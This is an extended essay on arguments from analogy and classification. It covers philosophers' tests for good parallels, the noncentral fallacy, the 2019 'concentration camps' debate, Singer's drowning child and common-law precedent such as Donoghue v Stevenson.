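Norton, a philosopher of science, doubts that any general procedure can separate good analogies from bad ones. He argues that whenever philosophers add a condition to deal with one counterexample, another turns up. He also finds a causal condition inadequate. Living underwater is causally connected with having gills, but whales have none. Waves in air and water need something to travel through, and for much of the nineteenth century that seemed an excellent reason to believe in an ether that carried light.

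According to Norton, a parallel is good only if some particular fact, which he calls the *fact of analogy*, covers both cases. In 1610 Galileo saw points of light on the dark part of the moon, just ahead of the advancing edge of sunlight. On earth the rising sun lights the mountain tops while the plains are still in shadow, so he concluded that the moon had mountains, and he estimated their height fairly well. Norton says the inference was justified because sunlight travels in straight lines and casts shadows in the same way in both places. The earth is just a convenient example of an uneven body lit from one side. For Melby, the corresponding fact might be that people who have forgotten an appointment will usually keep it if someone reminds them. If that is true in both towns, it justifies the forecast, and Harwick serves as evidence for it.

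Bartha accepts this account of Galileo but argues that people often reason well before they have found any such fact. The three medians of a triangle, the lines from each corner to the middle of the opposite side, meet at a point. A mathematician may reasonably guess that the four medians of a tetrahedron do the same, and only later find the general theorem that covers both. Archaeologists know that the San people of southern Africa use images to symbolise religious ideas and hallucinations, and they interpret similar images in much older European caves the same way. The generalisation "humans use such images for hallucinations" is far too broad to support that interpretation, and no better one is available. In cases like these, Bartha says, the reasoner hopes to find the shared fact, and the test requires only that nothing known rules it out.

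Norton (2020), in *Author's responses*, agrees with most of this but says it misses his point, which is about what justifies an inference rather than how people come to make it. The fact that justifies the inference has to be true, but the reasoner needn't be able to name it, just as many physicists rely on mathematical axioms they have never heard of. Without such a fact, the inference is a fallacy. By this standard, Norton says, the physicists who compared atoms to tuning forks had no warrant for what they inferred.

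That is a defensible use of the word "warrant", but it is little help to a council that has to vote on Thursday. On Norton's account, whether the physicists had reasoned well depended on discoveries made decades later. Bartha's test uses only what people know at the time, so the council can apply it, though it can pass the test and still be wrong. Neither philosopher would accept a parallel as a substitute for finding out whether forgetful people in Melby respond to reminders, but Norton's account is more useful for deciding what to do next because it identifies this as the question to investigate.

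### How much support a passed test gives

It is tempting to treat a successful parallel as one more piece of evidence, to be added to the rest. *Bayesians*, who represent confidence as a probability and revise it as evidence comes in, find this surprisingly hard to justify. They use Bayes' theorem:

Pr(*H* | *E*·*K*) = Pr(*H* | *K*) × Pr(*E* | *H*·*K*) / Pr(*E* | *K*)

New evidence *E* supports a hypothesis *H* if it makes *H* more probable than it was given only *K*, everything the person already knows.

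Before hearing how Harwick's trial went, a councillor in Melby thinks there is a 0.4 chance that reminders would work in her town. She thinks the chance that they worked in Harwick is 0.8 if they would work in Melby, and 0.4 if they wouldn't. Then she hears that Harwick's trial succeeded. Her probability for Melby should rise to 0.4 × 0.8 / (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.4), or about 0.57. The strength of the parallel depends on the gap between 0.8 and 0.4. A critical difference between the towns could close that gap, and if success in Harwick were equally likely either way, her probability for Melby should stay at 0.4.

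The theorem works in this case because the councillor has learned something new. But people who argue from parallels mostly appeal to events that everyone in the room already knows about. Suppose a colleague gives a speech about how much Melby resembles Harwick, and the councillor already knew all of it. The evidence is part of *K*, so its probability is 1 whether or not the hypothesis is true, and her confidence stays at 0.57. She also can't simply adopt a rule that raises her confidence whenever she hears a good parallel. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen argued that anyone who follows a rule for raising confidence without new evidence will accept as fair a set of bets that is certain to lose money, which philosophers call a *Dutch book*. And if the proposal is completely new, she may have no starting probability to revise.

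The Stanford Encyclopedia describes three ways out. One is to let a parallel help set the starting probability by showing that a new hypothesis is serious enough to test. Another is to let people revise their starting probabilities without any rule, although nobody can then say how large the revision should be. Archaeologists do something like this when they reinterpret old finds, and it seems to describe a councillor who had all the facts but had never put them together.

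The third way is to make new observations in the source case. Physicists can't visit a black hole, but they can build laboratory systems that obey similar equations, and some philosophers argue that radiation from these systems would be evidence that black holes radiate. Critics reply that nobody knows whether the equations describe real black holes. A second trial in Harwick would likewise give the council new evidence but leave the same doubt about whether Melby works like Harwick.

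Charles Darwin claimed very little for his parallel between natural selection and the breeding of domestic animals and plants. In an 1860 letter he wrote that such breeding, together with what people knew of the struggle for existence, made natural selection probable "in some very slight degree". This was enough for him to take up the hypothesis and see whether it explained a large number of facts, as he thought it did. Some historians dispute this account of his reasoning, but it describes well how a parallel can justify investigating a hypothesis that other evidence must then test.

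Bartha argues that passing the test should count for that much. If the council had known only as much about Harwick as it now knows about Melby, and nobody had tried the reminders, dismissing the idea would have been a mistake, since it went on to succeed. On the critical factors, Melby now matches Harwick as it was then, so dismissing the idea for Melby would also be a mistake. The argument doesn't show how likely the reminders are to work. It may also support too many analogies, as the Stanford Encyclopedia warns, because a vague enough list of critical factors will fit almost anywhere.

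The philosopher Azzouni rejects even this in *Syntactically Recharacterizing Analogies, Assessing Theories of Assessing Analogies*. In his view, analogies help people think up hypotheses, but general theories of analogy do nothing to justify them. Justification comes from knowledge of the particular subject and from later testing. He also suspects that people's sense of which old analogies were plausible is strongly influenced by knowing which ones succeeded. This is a problem for anyone who judges parallels by looking at famous examples, including Franklin's. But he and Bartha would probably both advise Melby's council to find out more before spending the money. The council could start by phoning fifty people who missed an appointment last month and asking why.

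## How a shared name can hide a relevant difference

The first step in Bartha's test is to state why the source case turned out as it did. A speaker who gives both cases the same name can skip that step. Suppose an opponent of Melby's text reminders calls them surveillance. The word lets the opponent compare the clinic to a police state without defending the comparison. The clinic does record attendance and contact people on their own phones, so the word is accurate on a loose definition. But people fear surveillance because they think of secret police opening letters, and the reminders are neither secret nor a threat to anyone.

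A speaker gives the target case a name whose definition it meets. Listeners think of typical things with that name and the features that make those things good or bad, then judge the target case as if it had the same features. The typical things are in effect the source case, and the features the target case lacks are a critical difference. Listeners easily overlook this difference because nobody has mentioned a source case.

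### The noncentral fallacy

In 2012 the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander called this the *noncentral fallacy* and, half seriously, the worst argument in the world. He imagined someone opposing a proposed statue of Martin Luther King because King was a criminal. The objection is true, since King was jailed in 1963 for marching through Birmingham, Alabama, in defiance of a court order. But people think badly of criminals because typical ones, such as muggers and bank robbers, act out of greed and prey on innocent people, and King did neither.

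The accurate reply to the charge that King was a criminal is that he was a good kind of criminal, but this is hard to say in front of an audience without sounding foolish. His admirers will be tempted to deny that he was a criminal, but then the argument is about whether he broke the law, which he did.

In other examples, the target case shares something bad with the typical ones but may also bring a benefit that they lack. Alexander took these examples from both left and right, and he pointed out that a bad argument for a position doesn't make the position wrong. Libertarians say that taxation is theft. Governments do take money from people whether or not they agree, but taxes, unlike burglary, pay for courts and hospitals. Opponents of the death penalty, who are mostly on the left, say that capital punishment is murder. An execution is a deliberate killing, but supporters believe that it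 deters crime or gives killers what they deserve. In both disputes, people have to weigh the shared wrong against the claimed benefit, and the slogan makes that seem unnecessary.

Another fault in the murder slogan is that murder is usually defined as *unlawful* killing, so a legal execution is not murder. People who call it murder presumably mean that it ought to be unlawful, which is the point in dispute. A later critic of Alexander called this the *sticker shortcut fallacy*. The speaker wants a conclusion that is hard to establish (the state should execute nobody), finds a related claim that everyone accepts (murder should be a crime), and uses a word that fits both to make agreement with one look like agreement with the other.

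The critic wanted this diagnosis to replace Alexander's, arguing that nobody can say which members of a category are central. Al Capone may be most people's idea of a criminal, but the court convicted him of tax evasion. A record company may associate "theft" with illegal downloads, and an office worker may associate it with a colleague who takes credit for other people's work. This is partly right, but people can often agree that one case is a clearer example than another even when they can't agree where the category ends. The critic's account also doesn't fit King, who had broken the law. It seems better to treat the two diagnoses as describing separate mistakes. "Criminal" fits King by definition and misleads only through its associations, whereas "murder" fits an execution only if the speaker's conclusion is already true.

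People can use a shared name to excuse something as well as to condemn it. In what another writer has called the *central fallacy*, a speaker defends a typical member of a category by pointing to a harmless, untypical one. Someone might argue that Martin Luther King was a criminal and a good man, so Al Capone can't have been all that bad. A minister who closes down newspapers might say that every country has censorship, since even the most liberal ones ban false advertisements for medicines. The writer had met the pattern mostly in debates about artificial intelligence, where people dismiss the fear of losing control of AI systems by remarking that drivers lose control of cars every day. But a car crash harms a handful of people at most, far fewer than people fear an AI system could harm.

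### When the name is fair

Matthew Barnett replied in *Defending the non-central fallacy* (2021) that Alexander had described the argument in its weakest form. People who say "X is Y" often mean that X has more in common with ordinary cases of Y than their listeners have noticed. Suppose someone says that animal farming is cruelty, and a meat-eater answers that typical cruelty is torture or child abuse, whereas farming is just a way of producing food. If torture is wrong because it makes its victims suffer against their will, farming may be wrong for the same reason. The meat-eater is right that farming is an atypical case, but this doesn't answer the argument.

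Barnett's main example is the libertarian philosopher Michael Huemer, who thinks that taxation really is theft. Huemer imagines running a charity for the poor that gets too few donations, so he stops well-off people in the street and takes their money at gunpoint. Everyone would call this theft, however well he spent the money. Governments also demand money and lock up people who refuse to pay. Huemer accepts that some thefts are justified, such as stealing bread to survive, and that a tax might be justified if it prevented a breakdown of social order. But nobody may steal to buy a painting, so he thinks it would probably be wrong to tax people to fund an art museum.

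Huemer states the reasons for this parity argument openly, and he could make it without the word "theft". It depends on two claims, that taxpayers have not consented and that the money was theirs to begin with. One of Barnett's readers argued that taxpayers do consent in a sense, since immigrants choose to come, residents use the roads and the police, and few people would opt out if they could. Barnett, drawing on Huemer, answered that people know they will have to pay whether or not they use the services, and that a kidnap victim who accepts food has not agreed to the kidnapping. In *The Myth of Ownership* (2002), the philosophers Liam Murphy and Thomas Nagel questioned the second claim. They argued that property rights depend on a legal system that taxes support, so nobody has a prior claim to all of their pre-tax income. Whether or not Huemer's argument survives these objections, his opponents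 can tell which of his claims to dispute.

An accusation of fallacy can also protect a bad practice, because most people who defend a practice believe that theirs is the exception. Barnett imagines a tribe that throws people into lava after every solar eclipse. When anthropologists call this barbaric ritual sacrifice, the chief accuses them of the noncentral fallacy, arguing that the unjust sacrifices are the ones other tribes make to false gods.

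*Revisiting Non-centrality* objects that calling something a fallacy tends to shut down the conversation. Its author prefers to list how a case is typical and how it isn't. Affirmative action resembles ordinary racism in treating people differently by race, and arguably in raising tensions between races and giving some people opportunities they don't deserve. It differs in arguably making opportunities more equal and reducing racism. The author doubts that such a list will change many minds about whether affirmative action is racist, but thinks it can show opponents where they disagree. Using the list this way is better than counting the similarities and differences.

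Alexander allowed that a firm rule may be worth keeping even for cases it doesn't fit well. If people may steal whenever they think the benefits outweigh the harm, they will usually decide in their own favour, so "never steal" may work better in practice than a more exact rule. Alexander calls such a rule a *Schelling fence*, after the economist Thomas Schelling. An opponent of the death penalty could say that a state which may never kill a prisoner is safer than one which decides which prisoners deserve to die. This is a prediction that exceptions will spread, so it needs evidence. In the case of taxation, the evidence is against it, since governments have collected taxes for thousands of years and their citizens still disapprove of burglary.

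A *deontologist*, who holds that some acts are wrong whatever their results, may reject Alexander's analysis. Alexander explains the wrongness of murder mainly by what it does to people: the victim wanted to live, the family grieves and the public is afraid. Someone who thinks it is wrong to kill any defenceless person on purpose will say that an execution has the one feature that makes murder wrong. Alexander suspects that much of deontology is an attempt to formalise the noncentral fallacy, though he admits that this is controversial. The charge seems unfair to deontologists who recognise all the differences between an executioner and a murderer but deny that any of them matters. They still have to argue that the differences don't matter, rather than just call the execution murder.

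### Older accounts of the same problem

Philosophers and social scientists had described parts of this problem long before Alexander. In 1938 the American philosopher Charles Stevenson wrote about *persuasive definitions*, which change what a familiar word describes but keep its emotional force, to redirect people's attitudes. In his example, a community admires people it calls cultured, meaning that they have read widely and know the arts. Someone then claims that the real meaning of culture is imaginative sensitivity. If the community accepts this definition, it will start to admire imaginatively sensitive people, whether or not they have read anything. Someone who says that taxation is theft in the *true* sense of the word may be offering a persuasive definition, whereas someone who calls King a criminal doesn't need a new definition, because the ordinary one already covers him.

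Once a definition is in place, the rest of the reasoning is simple. Macagno (2017), in *The Logical and Pragmatic Structure of Arguments from Analogy*, sets out a form that he and Douglas Walton call the *argument from classification*:

1. Anything that fits definition D is a G.
2. This case fits definition D.
3. So this case is a G.

An analogy can supply a definition of a term, such as "possession", that nobody has defended. Macagno's example is *Popov v. Hayashi*, a 2002 California case about a valuable baseball that a famous player had hit into the crowd. Popov stopped the ball with his glove but lost it before he could secure it. One argument in his favour was that a hunter takes possession of an animal by mortally wounding it, and a whaler takes possession of a whale by harpooning it, although neither has caught the animal yet. By analogy, Popov possessed the ball once he had begun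 to take control of it. The reason for the hunting rule is that the wound helps to bring about the capture. Macagno thinks this reason hardly applies to baseballs. That is debatable, since a ball already in a glove may be at least as secure as a wounded deer, but he is right that the comparison left the reason out.

In *Adams v. New Jersey Steamboat Co.*, a New York case of 1896, the court called a steamboat with private cabins "a floating inn" and gave its owners the same duties towards passengers that innkeepers had towards guests. The court explained that innkeepers had those duties because guests had to place unusual trust in them, and because they had unusual opportunities to rob or cheat their guests. The same was true of a steamboat company whose passengers slept on board. A reader can assess this reasoning without accepting the phrase "floating inn".

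The political scientist Giovanni Sartori warned in 1970 against *conceptual stretching*. A concept with many defining features covers few cases, so a researcher who wants to cover more has to drop some of the features. This is fine if done openly, but a researcher stretches the concept by applying the old name to new cases without making clear which features were dropped. If political participation means taking part by choice, it doesn't include a factory worker whom the ruling party has ordered to attend a rally. A researcher who counts the worker anyway may find a great deal of participation in a dictatorship, and readers will assume it was voluntary.

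In 1904, the psychologist Edward Thorndike described a similar mistake in measurement, the *jingle fallacy*, in which people assume that two things are the same because they have the same name. Japan's official count of homeless people covers people living in places such as streets, parks and riverbanks, while New Zealand's also includes people staying temporarily in someone else's home. A New Zealand minister who attributed the whole gap between the two figures to better Japanese housing policy would overlook the part of the gap caused by the different definitions. People can make this mistake without reacting emotionally to the name, so it can distort a forecast as easily as a moral judgement. "Decriminalization", for example, referred to rather different arrangements in Portugal and Oregon.

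### "Concentration camps" at the US border

On 17 June 2019 Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democratic congresswoman from New York, said in a live video that the government was running concentration camps for migrants on the Mexican border. She also used the phrase "Never Again", which many people associate with the Holocaust. Liz Cheney, a senior House Republican, replied that Ocasio-Cortez was demeaning the memory of six million murdered Jews. Ocasio-Cortez answered that concentration camps differ from death camps, and that experts define them as "the mass detention of civilians without trial" (Frazee, 2019, *The Ocasio-Cortez and Cheney dispute over 'concentration camps,' explained*).

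She was right about the distinction. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *The Nazi Camp System* classes Belzec, Sobibor and Treblinka as killing centres, which the SS never designated as concentration camps. The term is also older than the Nazis. Jacobson and Sherman (2019), in *Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez said the U.S. is running concentration camps*, trace it to wars in South Africa, Cuba and the Philippines around 1900, when armies moved civilians into camps to cut guerrillas off from their support. Disease and starvation often followed. In 2018 Chief Justice John Roberts used the term for the camps where the United States held Japanese Americans during the Second World War.

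But the US Holocaust Memorial Museum adds that the Nazis gave the term "concentration camp" its "current connotations". Ocasio-Cortez relied on a definition broad enough to include the camps of the Boer War, but by saying "Never Again" she invited her audience to think of Auschwitz. Her critics could reasonably say that she wanted the force of a comparison to Auschwitz but was defending only a comparison to the Boer War camps.

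The definition was also in doubt. Ocasio-Cortez took hers from Andrea Pitzer, a journalist who had written a history of concentration camps. The short version in the tweet is broad enough to include a large quarantine station. Pitzer later gave Five Books a longer version, in which the state usually detains people more for "some aspect of identity", such as religion or race, than for anything they have done. Under that version, it matters whether the government was holding migrants for who they were or for crossing the border. The Museum's general definition sets no minimum number of detainees, but it requires that the regime sees them as a security risk and that no court can review their detention. Under that definition, it matters whether courts had that power over the migrants' detention.

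Historians disagreed about whether the term was helpful. Federico Finchelstein, who studies fascism, said he would use it too. In WashU's *Defining ‘concentration camps’*, the scholar Walke defended it, arguing that the term has a long history and that seeking asylum is not illegal. Several of the historians whom Jacobson and Sherman consulted thought the main difference was the purpose of the camps. Lance Janda, who opposed the detention policy, said the government was not rounding up citizens or holding minorities indefinitely to suppress dissent. Richard Breitman said the term "confuses more than it explains", though he acknowledged that it shows where dehumanisation might lead.

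On 24 June the Museum announced that it "unequivocally rejects efforts to create analogies between the Holocaust and other events" (full statement in Religion News Service, *Thou shalt not compare historical horrors?*, 2019). According to the Los Angeles Times (2019), it referred readers to a position paper from the year before by its historian Friedberg. *Why Holocaust Analogies Are Dangerous* took examples from both sides. Some conservatives had likened the school-shooting survivors of Parkland, Florida, to the Hitler Youth because they campaigned for gun control. A former head of the CIA had criticised border policy with a photograph of the railway tracks at Auschwitz. Friedberg argued that such comparisons turn Holocaust survivors' lives into debating points, reduce a complicated history to a morality tale and stop people from discussing the actual problem.

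A week later, nearly 600 scholars, by the New York Review of Books' count, asked the Museum to retract its statement. They came from law, philosophy and music as well as history. They objected that a ban on all comparison "makes learning from the past almost impossible", but their letter in the Review, *An Open Letter to the Director of the US Holocaust Memorial Museum*, does not call the border sites concentration camps. The columnist at Religion News Service similarly noted that the Museum's own shop sells books about other genocides, though he also thought that people were far too quick to compare things to the Holocaust.

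Friedberg's essay makes a good case against careless comparisons, and the one with the Hitler Youth surely was careless, but the essay doesn't support the Museum's much broader statement. Even a historian who thinks the Holocaust was unlike any other event can only show this by comparing it with other events. The scholars were right about that, but their letter didn't settle whether Ocasio-Cortez's comparison was careful.

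According to The Intercept (2019), few people disputed that conditions at the sites were terrible. A government watchdog had found migrants in "standing-room-only conditions" for days or weeks, according to Good Morning America's *Reps. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, Liz Cheney spar over 'concentration camp' comment*. Lawyers who interviewed 60 children near El Paso reported too little food, water and sanitation, and children looking after other children. Seven Holocaust museums that rejected the comparison on 19 June also called the conditions "deplorable", in a statement reproduced in the Holocaust Museum Houston's *Why Holocaust Analogies Are Dangerous* (2019).

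People who disagreed about whether to call the migrant detention sites "concentration camps" largely agreed about the facts that called for action. The House was about to vote on $4.5 billion for border security and humanitarian aid, and members could decide how to vote without settling what the term meant. Butler (2019), in *‘They are concentration camps’*, thought that Ocasio-Cortez was right but suspected that the camps' defenders were relieved to be arguing about terminology. In Ocasio-Cortez's defence, the term may have drawn more attention to the sites than another inspector's report would have. The argument was still going in January 2026, when Salon (2026) described people who had moved from asking whether American immigration detention resembled a concentration camp system to asking which one it most resembled.

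### Replacing the name with its features

The remedy is to argue without the name:

1. Take the name out and describe the target case in plain terms.
2. List the features that justify the usual judgement of typical cases.
3. Check whether the target case has each of them.

A reader's comment on *Defending the non-central fallacy* offers a template for testing whether a shared name hides a relevant difference: people dislike Y because most examples of it have feature Z, but X lacks Z and counts as Y only because of W, which matters much less. The template can be applied to the objection that Martin Luther King shouldn't have a statue because he was a criminal. People dislike criminals because most of them harm others for gain, but King didn't, and he counts as a criminal only because he broke a law against peaceful protest. This difference answers most of the objection.

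The same sentence is much less convincing for animal farming. Someone would have to claim that people dislike cruelty because it hurts humans, and that farming counts as cruelty only because it makes animals suffer, which matters much less. Many people think animal suffering matters a good deal, so the accusation of cruelty still stands, and the two sides can go on to discuss how much protection animals deserve.

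The table applies the method to the dispute of 2019. The right-hand column relies mainly on the facts that Jacobson and Sherman collected.

| Reason for condemning the camps | Nazi concentration camps | US detention of migrants, June 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| The state holds civilians without a criminal trial | Yes | Yes, while they await deportation or a decision on their case |
| No court can intervene | Yes | No, although detainees' access to the courts varied |
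| The state holds people for who they are | Yes | In dispute |
| The purpose is to crush opponents or exploit labour | Yes | No, according to several historians |
| Conditions are inhumane | Forced labour, hunger and violence | Overcrowding at some sites, with too little food, water and sanitation |
| The authorities murder prisoners as a matter of policy | Yes | No, although some detainees died |

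Which rows matter depends on the conclusion. An argument that Congress should pay for food and beds needs only the row about conditions, and doesn't need the Nazi column. The claim that the border sites are as bad as Dachau depends on nearly every row, and several of them count against it.

"Never Again" can also be a predictive parallel, warning about the future. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Nazi Camps* describes Dachau in 1933 as a camp used mainly for political prisoners, and the first killing centre for Jews opened only in December 1941. This is a good reason to watch any system that holds large numbers of people outside the ordinary courts. But the United States also held Japanese Americans in camps, and that did not end in mass murder. Anyone who thinks mass murder is *likely* has to explain what drove the Nazi system towards it and show that the same cause is present at the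 border. The warning needs much less support if the proposal is only to let in more inspectors.

Replacing a name with a description doesn't always settle a dispute, because the words in the description can be ambiguous too. Huemer replaces "theft" with "taking property without consent", but "consent" may mean a signature, a vote or a decision not to emigrate, and the two sides may have to say which they mean. A court may be unable to drop the name at all. The judge in *Popov v. Hayashi* had to decide what counted as possession, because ownership of the ball depended on it. A judge in that position can still ask what the rule is for, as the steamboat court did.

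## Parallels used to demand equal treatment

Huemer's comparison of taxation with collecting charity at gunpoint is a parity argument, which usually takes the form "you accept this in case A, so you must accept it in case B". *By Parity of Reasoning* (Woods and Hudak, 1989) treats arguments from analogy in general as claims that two arguments either both succeed or both fail. This account fits Huemer's argument well, but it is too broad because it does not fit analogies used to make forecasts.

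### Why an invented case can be enough

In *Analogies and Missing Premises*, Govier (1989) calls predictive parallels *inductive analogies* and parity arguments *a priori analogies*. Her inductive example is the argument that citizens can abolish war because reform movements abolished slavery. The argument fails if slavery ended for some other reason, and it weakens if armies resist reform better than slave-owners did. A made-up country that had abolished slavery by petition would not support the argument, because its history would only be the author's guess.

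One of her a priori examples is a 1989 letter to *Time* magazine about Frank Lorenzo, the chairman of Eastern Airlines, who had asked a bankruptcy court to protect the company from its creditors. The writer compared him to a young man who kills his parents and then begs the judge for mercy because he is an orphan. This young man, like Thomson's violinist, need not exist, because the comparison relies on the judgment readers actually make of him.

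The facts about the target case still matter. The letter accused Lorenzo of stripping Eastern of its most valuable assets and then pleading poverty. If he hadn't done this, the comparison was unfair to him. Guarini makes a similar point in a commentary on Govier, saying that some of her a priori examples have a strong empirical side.

Invented cases also have a drawback, since their authors can remove any uncertainty. Thomson's violinist will certainly die if the kidnapped person leaves and will certainly recover if that person stays for nine months. Readers may reach a firm verdict because the outcomes are certain, and then apply it to a real case where nobody knows what will happen.

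### The drowning child

Peter Singer wrote *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972) while refugees from East Bengal were dying for lack of food, shelter and medical care. He imagined walking past a shallow pond in which a child is drowning. Wading in would muddy his clothes, but almost everyone agrees that he ought to rescue the child. Singer argued that people in rich countries ought, for the same reason, to give far more than they do to save lives abroad. He also criticised governments, noting that Britain had given Bengal £14.75 million but had already spent more than £275 million developing Concorde, a supersonic airliner.

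Rescuing a child from a pond differs from giving to famine relief in many ways. One can test whether a difference matters morally by changing the pond case in that respect alone and seeing whether our judgment of it changes.

If the rescuer were 5,000 miles away, watching through a camera, and could drain the pond by pressing a button, most people would say that he must press it. Distance alone therefore doesn't seem to affect the duty to rescue. It usually matters indirectly, because people far away tend to know less about a danger and can do less about it. The philosopher Frances Kamm nevertheless argues that being near someone can in itself strengthen the duty to rescue them. Governments may also owe more to their own citizens than to foreigners, but that duty depends on citizenship, which a British citizen keeps while in Bengal.

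Suppose that ten other adults are standing around the pond and none of them moves. The child is in just as much danger, and it would be odd to say that the passer-by has only a fraction of a duty. The verdict changes if one of the others has already reached the child, so the duty depends on what the others do rather than on how many there are. Singer accepted that if everyone in his position gave £5, nobody would have to give more, but he pointed out that not everyone would. Liam Murphy has argued that people need only do what would be their fair share if everyone helped. Applied to the pond, this seems to mean that if two children are drowning and the only other bystander walks off, the passer-by may save one child and go home, which is hard to accept.

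Certainty does matter to the comparison. Suppose saving the child would ruin the passer-by's £200 suit. If £200 sent abroad has a one in twenty chance of saving a life, each life saved costs £4,000 on average, roughly what the charity evaluator GiveWell estimates for the most effective programmes. The fairer comparison is with a passer-by who must pay £4,000 to get the child out. Many people would still say he should pay if he can afford it, but less confidently. Aid can also do harm. The economist Angus Deaton argues that it can make governments less answerable to their own people, a risk that pulling a child out of a pond doesn't carry.

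Repetition may be the hardest difference for Singer to answer. The child in the pond needs help once, whereas a donor who has saved one life could save another the next day. If there were a child in the pond every morning for forty years, many people would no longer say that the passer-by must go in every time, but they would still expect him to do a good deal. Repetition therefore limits how much Singer can ask of donors on the basis of the parallel, but it doesn't show that they may give nothing.

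### Does the argument need a general rule?

Singer also stated a principle: people ought to prevent something bad if they can do so without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance. Given this principle and the facts about famine, his conclusion follows without the drowning child. *Deductivists* think that every good parity argument has this form once someone has filled in the missing rule. Waller (2001), in *Classifying and Analyzing Analogies*, sets it out in four steps:

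1. Both sides agree about the source case.
2. The most plausible reason for their judgement is that they accept a certain principle.
3. The target case falls under the same principle.
4. So consistency requires the same judgement about the target case.

Waller suggests that the principle behind Thomson's violinist case is that people have no obligation to save or sustain a life if they have done nothing to take on that obligation.

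Some theorists conclude that the comparison is only a way of discovering the rule. Liao (2024), in *The Distinctiveness Problem of Analogical Arguments*, calls this the *eliminative view*. One of his examples is Hendrik Kaptein, a legal theorist who wrote about the steamboat that a New York court treated as a floating inn. Kaptein thought the ruling really rested on a general duty of care on anyone who offers accommodation for the night, and that the likeness to inns was just a convenient starting point.

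Aristotle saw an advantage in leaving the rule out. His *Topics* describes an *argument from likeness*, which, unlike his argument about Thebes, doesn't use a general statement. For example, if knowing one of two opposites involves knowing the other, then perceiving one should involve perceiving the other. He recommended such arguments to debaters because "the universal involved is less patent" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). This is shrewd advice for winning a debate, but it should make listeners wary, because an opponent who can't see the general rule also can't see what else they may be agreeing to.

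Govier leaves out the general claim for a different reason. She accepts that some such claim must be true if a parity argument is right, but denies that it is one of the premises. People can often "see or sense important resemblances" before they can describe them fully. A critic who writes down a general claim may choose the wrong features and then refute something the speaker never relied on. She also agrees with the logician Stephen Barker that the general claim is usually more doubtful than the conclusion it is meant to support.

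Waller replied that nobody said critical thinking was easy. Suppose one person says the violinist parallel fails because a pregnant woman is biologically related to the fetus, and another says this is irrelevant. They can only repeat themselves until they ask *why* the kidnapped person may leave. Govier (2002), in *Should a priori analogies be regarded as deductive arguments?*, agreed that this question is useful. But she argued that if critics have to think so hard to find the principle, it can't have been an implicit premise of the original argument.

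Juthe (2015), in *Analogical Argument Schemes and Complex Argumentation*, argues that the reasoning goes straight from one particular case to another. It depends on a feature that justifies the verdict in the source case, without any claim that the feature always or even usually justifies such a verdict. Botting (2017), in *The Cumulative Force of Analogies*, objects that an argument can refer to the source case and still be deductive, as Waller's does. Waller concludes only that accepting one judgement and rejecting the other would be inconsistent, and a person can restore consistency by changing their mind about the source case.

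Juthe (2019), in *A Defense of Analogy Inference as Sui generis*, replied with the example "This is a banana, and bananas are healthy, so this is healthy". This argument has to mention bananas, but nobody would call it a special kind of argument, an "argument by bananas". Similarly, Waller's version mentions the source case but never has to compare it with the target, because anyone who accepts the principle can apply it to the target directly.

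Juthe seems to be right about this, but Botting had already conceded a more important point, that several source cases are more convincing than one. Someone unsure what to conclude from the pond may be more persuaded after also considering a child in a burning car and another choking in a restaurant. If the pond and the principle already guaranteed the conclusion, the other two cases would add nothing. Botting therefore gave up deductivism, though he preferred an inductive account to Juthe's. A deductivist could plausibly answer that the extra cases make the principle more credible, but then the step from the cases to the principle is not deductive.

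In Liao's own account, people first weigh the relevant similarities against the relevant differences to arrive at a principle, then apply it to the target case, allowing for exceptions. With the violinist, the similarities are that the people involved didn't cause the situation, both lives have value, both the violinist and the fetus will suffer severely without help, and someone is forcing another person to provide that help. The differences are that the woman and the fetus are blood relatives and that the violinist is an autonomous adult. The comparison is therefore part of the argument, but Liao doesn't say how much each item should weigh, so people who disagree about the importance of blood ties may arrive at different principles.

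The practical question is whether a critic may demand the rule and then attack it with counterexamples. Singer's pond is a counterexample to the principle that Waller found in the violinist case. The passer-by has done nothing to take on an obligation to the child, but he has one anyway. This does little damage to Thomson's argument, because she could limit the principle to burdens as heavy as nine months' use of one's body. The narrower principle would still cover both the violinist and the pregnancy. (Thomson herself thought it would be indecent to refuse if the violinist needed only an hour.)

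Another of Govier's examples is a weaker argument. In a letter to a Cape Town newspaper, a writer asked whether smokers would eat half-chewed food from someone else's plate, and complained that they expect other people to inhale smoke they have exhaled. Govier tries out the rule that nobody should expect others to take in substances that someone else has partly used and contaminated. That rule is too broad, because everyone in a crowded room breathes air that others have breathed out. The letter writer could limit it to substances as harmful as smoke, but then the half-chewed food would no longer support the argument, because it is mainly disgusting rather than harmful.

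Freeman (2013) adds the condition "other things being equal" to the argument about smoke. This allows for unusual exceptions, but if the speaker never says what the other things are, no counterexample can count against the argument. It seems fair for a critic to ask for the rule behind a parallel, and for the speaker to revise that rule after a counterexample. The parallel becomes doubtful when no revised rule both avoids the counterexample and covers the two cases for the same reason.

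### Precedent in the courts

Judges have long revised rules in this way. In common-law countries such as England and the United States, a court must generally follow the decisions of higher courts. A reader can reject Singer's verdict on the pond, but a lower-court judge who thinks a binding precedent is wrong must still follow it or *distinguish* it by showing a relevant difference.

In *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), May Donoghue said that ginger beer from a bottle containing a dead snail had made her ill. A friend had bought it for her, so she had no contract with the café or the manufacturer. The House of Lords, then the highest court for Scottish civil cases, ruled by three to two that the manufacturer would be liable if her account was true. According to the Scottish Law Reports, if products reach consumers as they left the factory, with "no reasonable possibility of intermediate examination",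 and carelessness could cause injury, the manufacturer owes those consumers a duty of care.

Lord Atkin, one of the majority, drew on a 1929 case about unloading maize at a dock. A firm of stevedores had supplied rope slings for lifting the bags, and the dockside porters had no chance to examine them. The House of Lords decided in favour of an injured porter. Rope slings and ginger beer have little in common, but in both cases the injured person had to rely on someone else's care.

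Courts soon had to decide how far the ruling in *Donoghue* went. In *Haseldine v Daw*, a lift in a block of flats fell down its shaft because engineers had repaired it badly. ICLR's report of the case (1941) lists the liability of repairers among the issues. *Donoghue* concerned the manufacturer of a drink, but the Court of Appeal extended its principle to the engineers who had repaired the lift and held them liable to an injured passenger. The passenger had depended on their care much as Donoghue had depended on the manufacturer's.

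A 1905 case looked like a closer match, but Lord Atkin had already explained in *Donoghue* why it raised a different question. A van driver was injured after a careless repair, sued the repairer and lost. The driver had argued that if a repairer did careless work under a contract with the van's owner, anyone the owner employed automatically had a claim. Atkin agreed with the earlier court that this was far too wide. The driver's defeat therefore didn't settle whether a repairer could owe a duty for some other reason.

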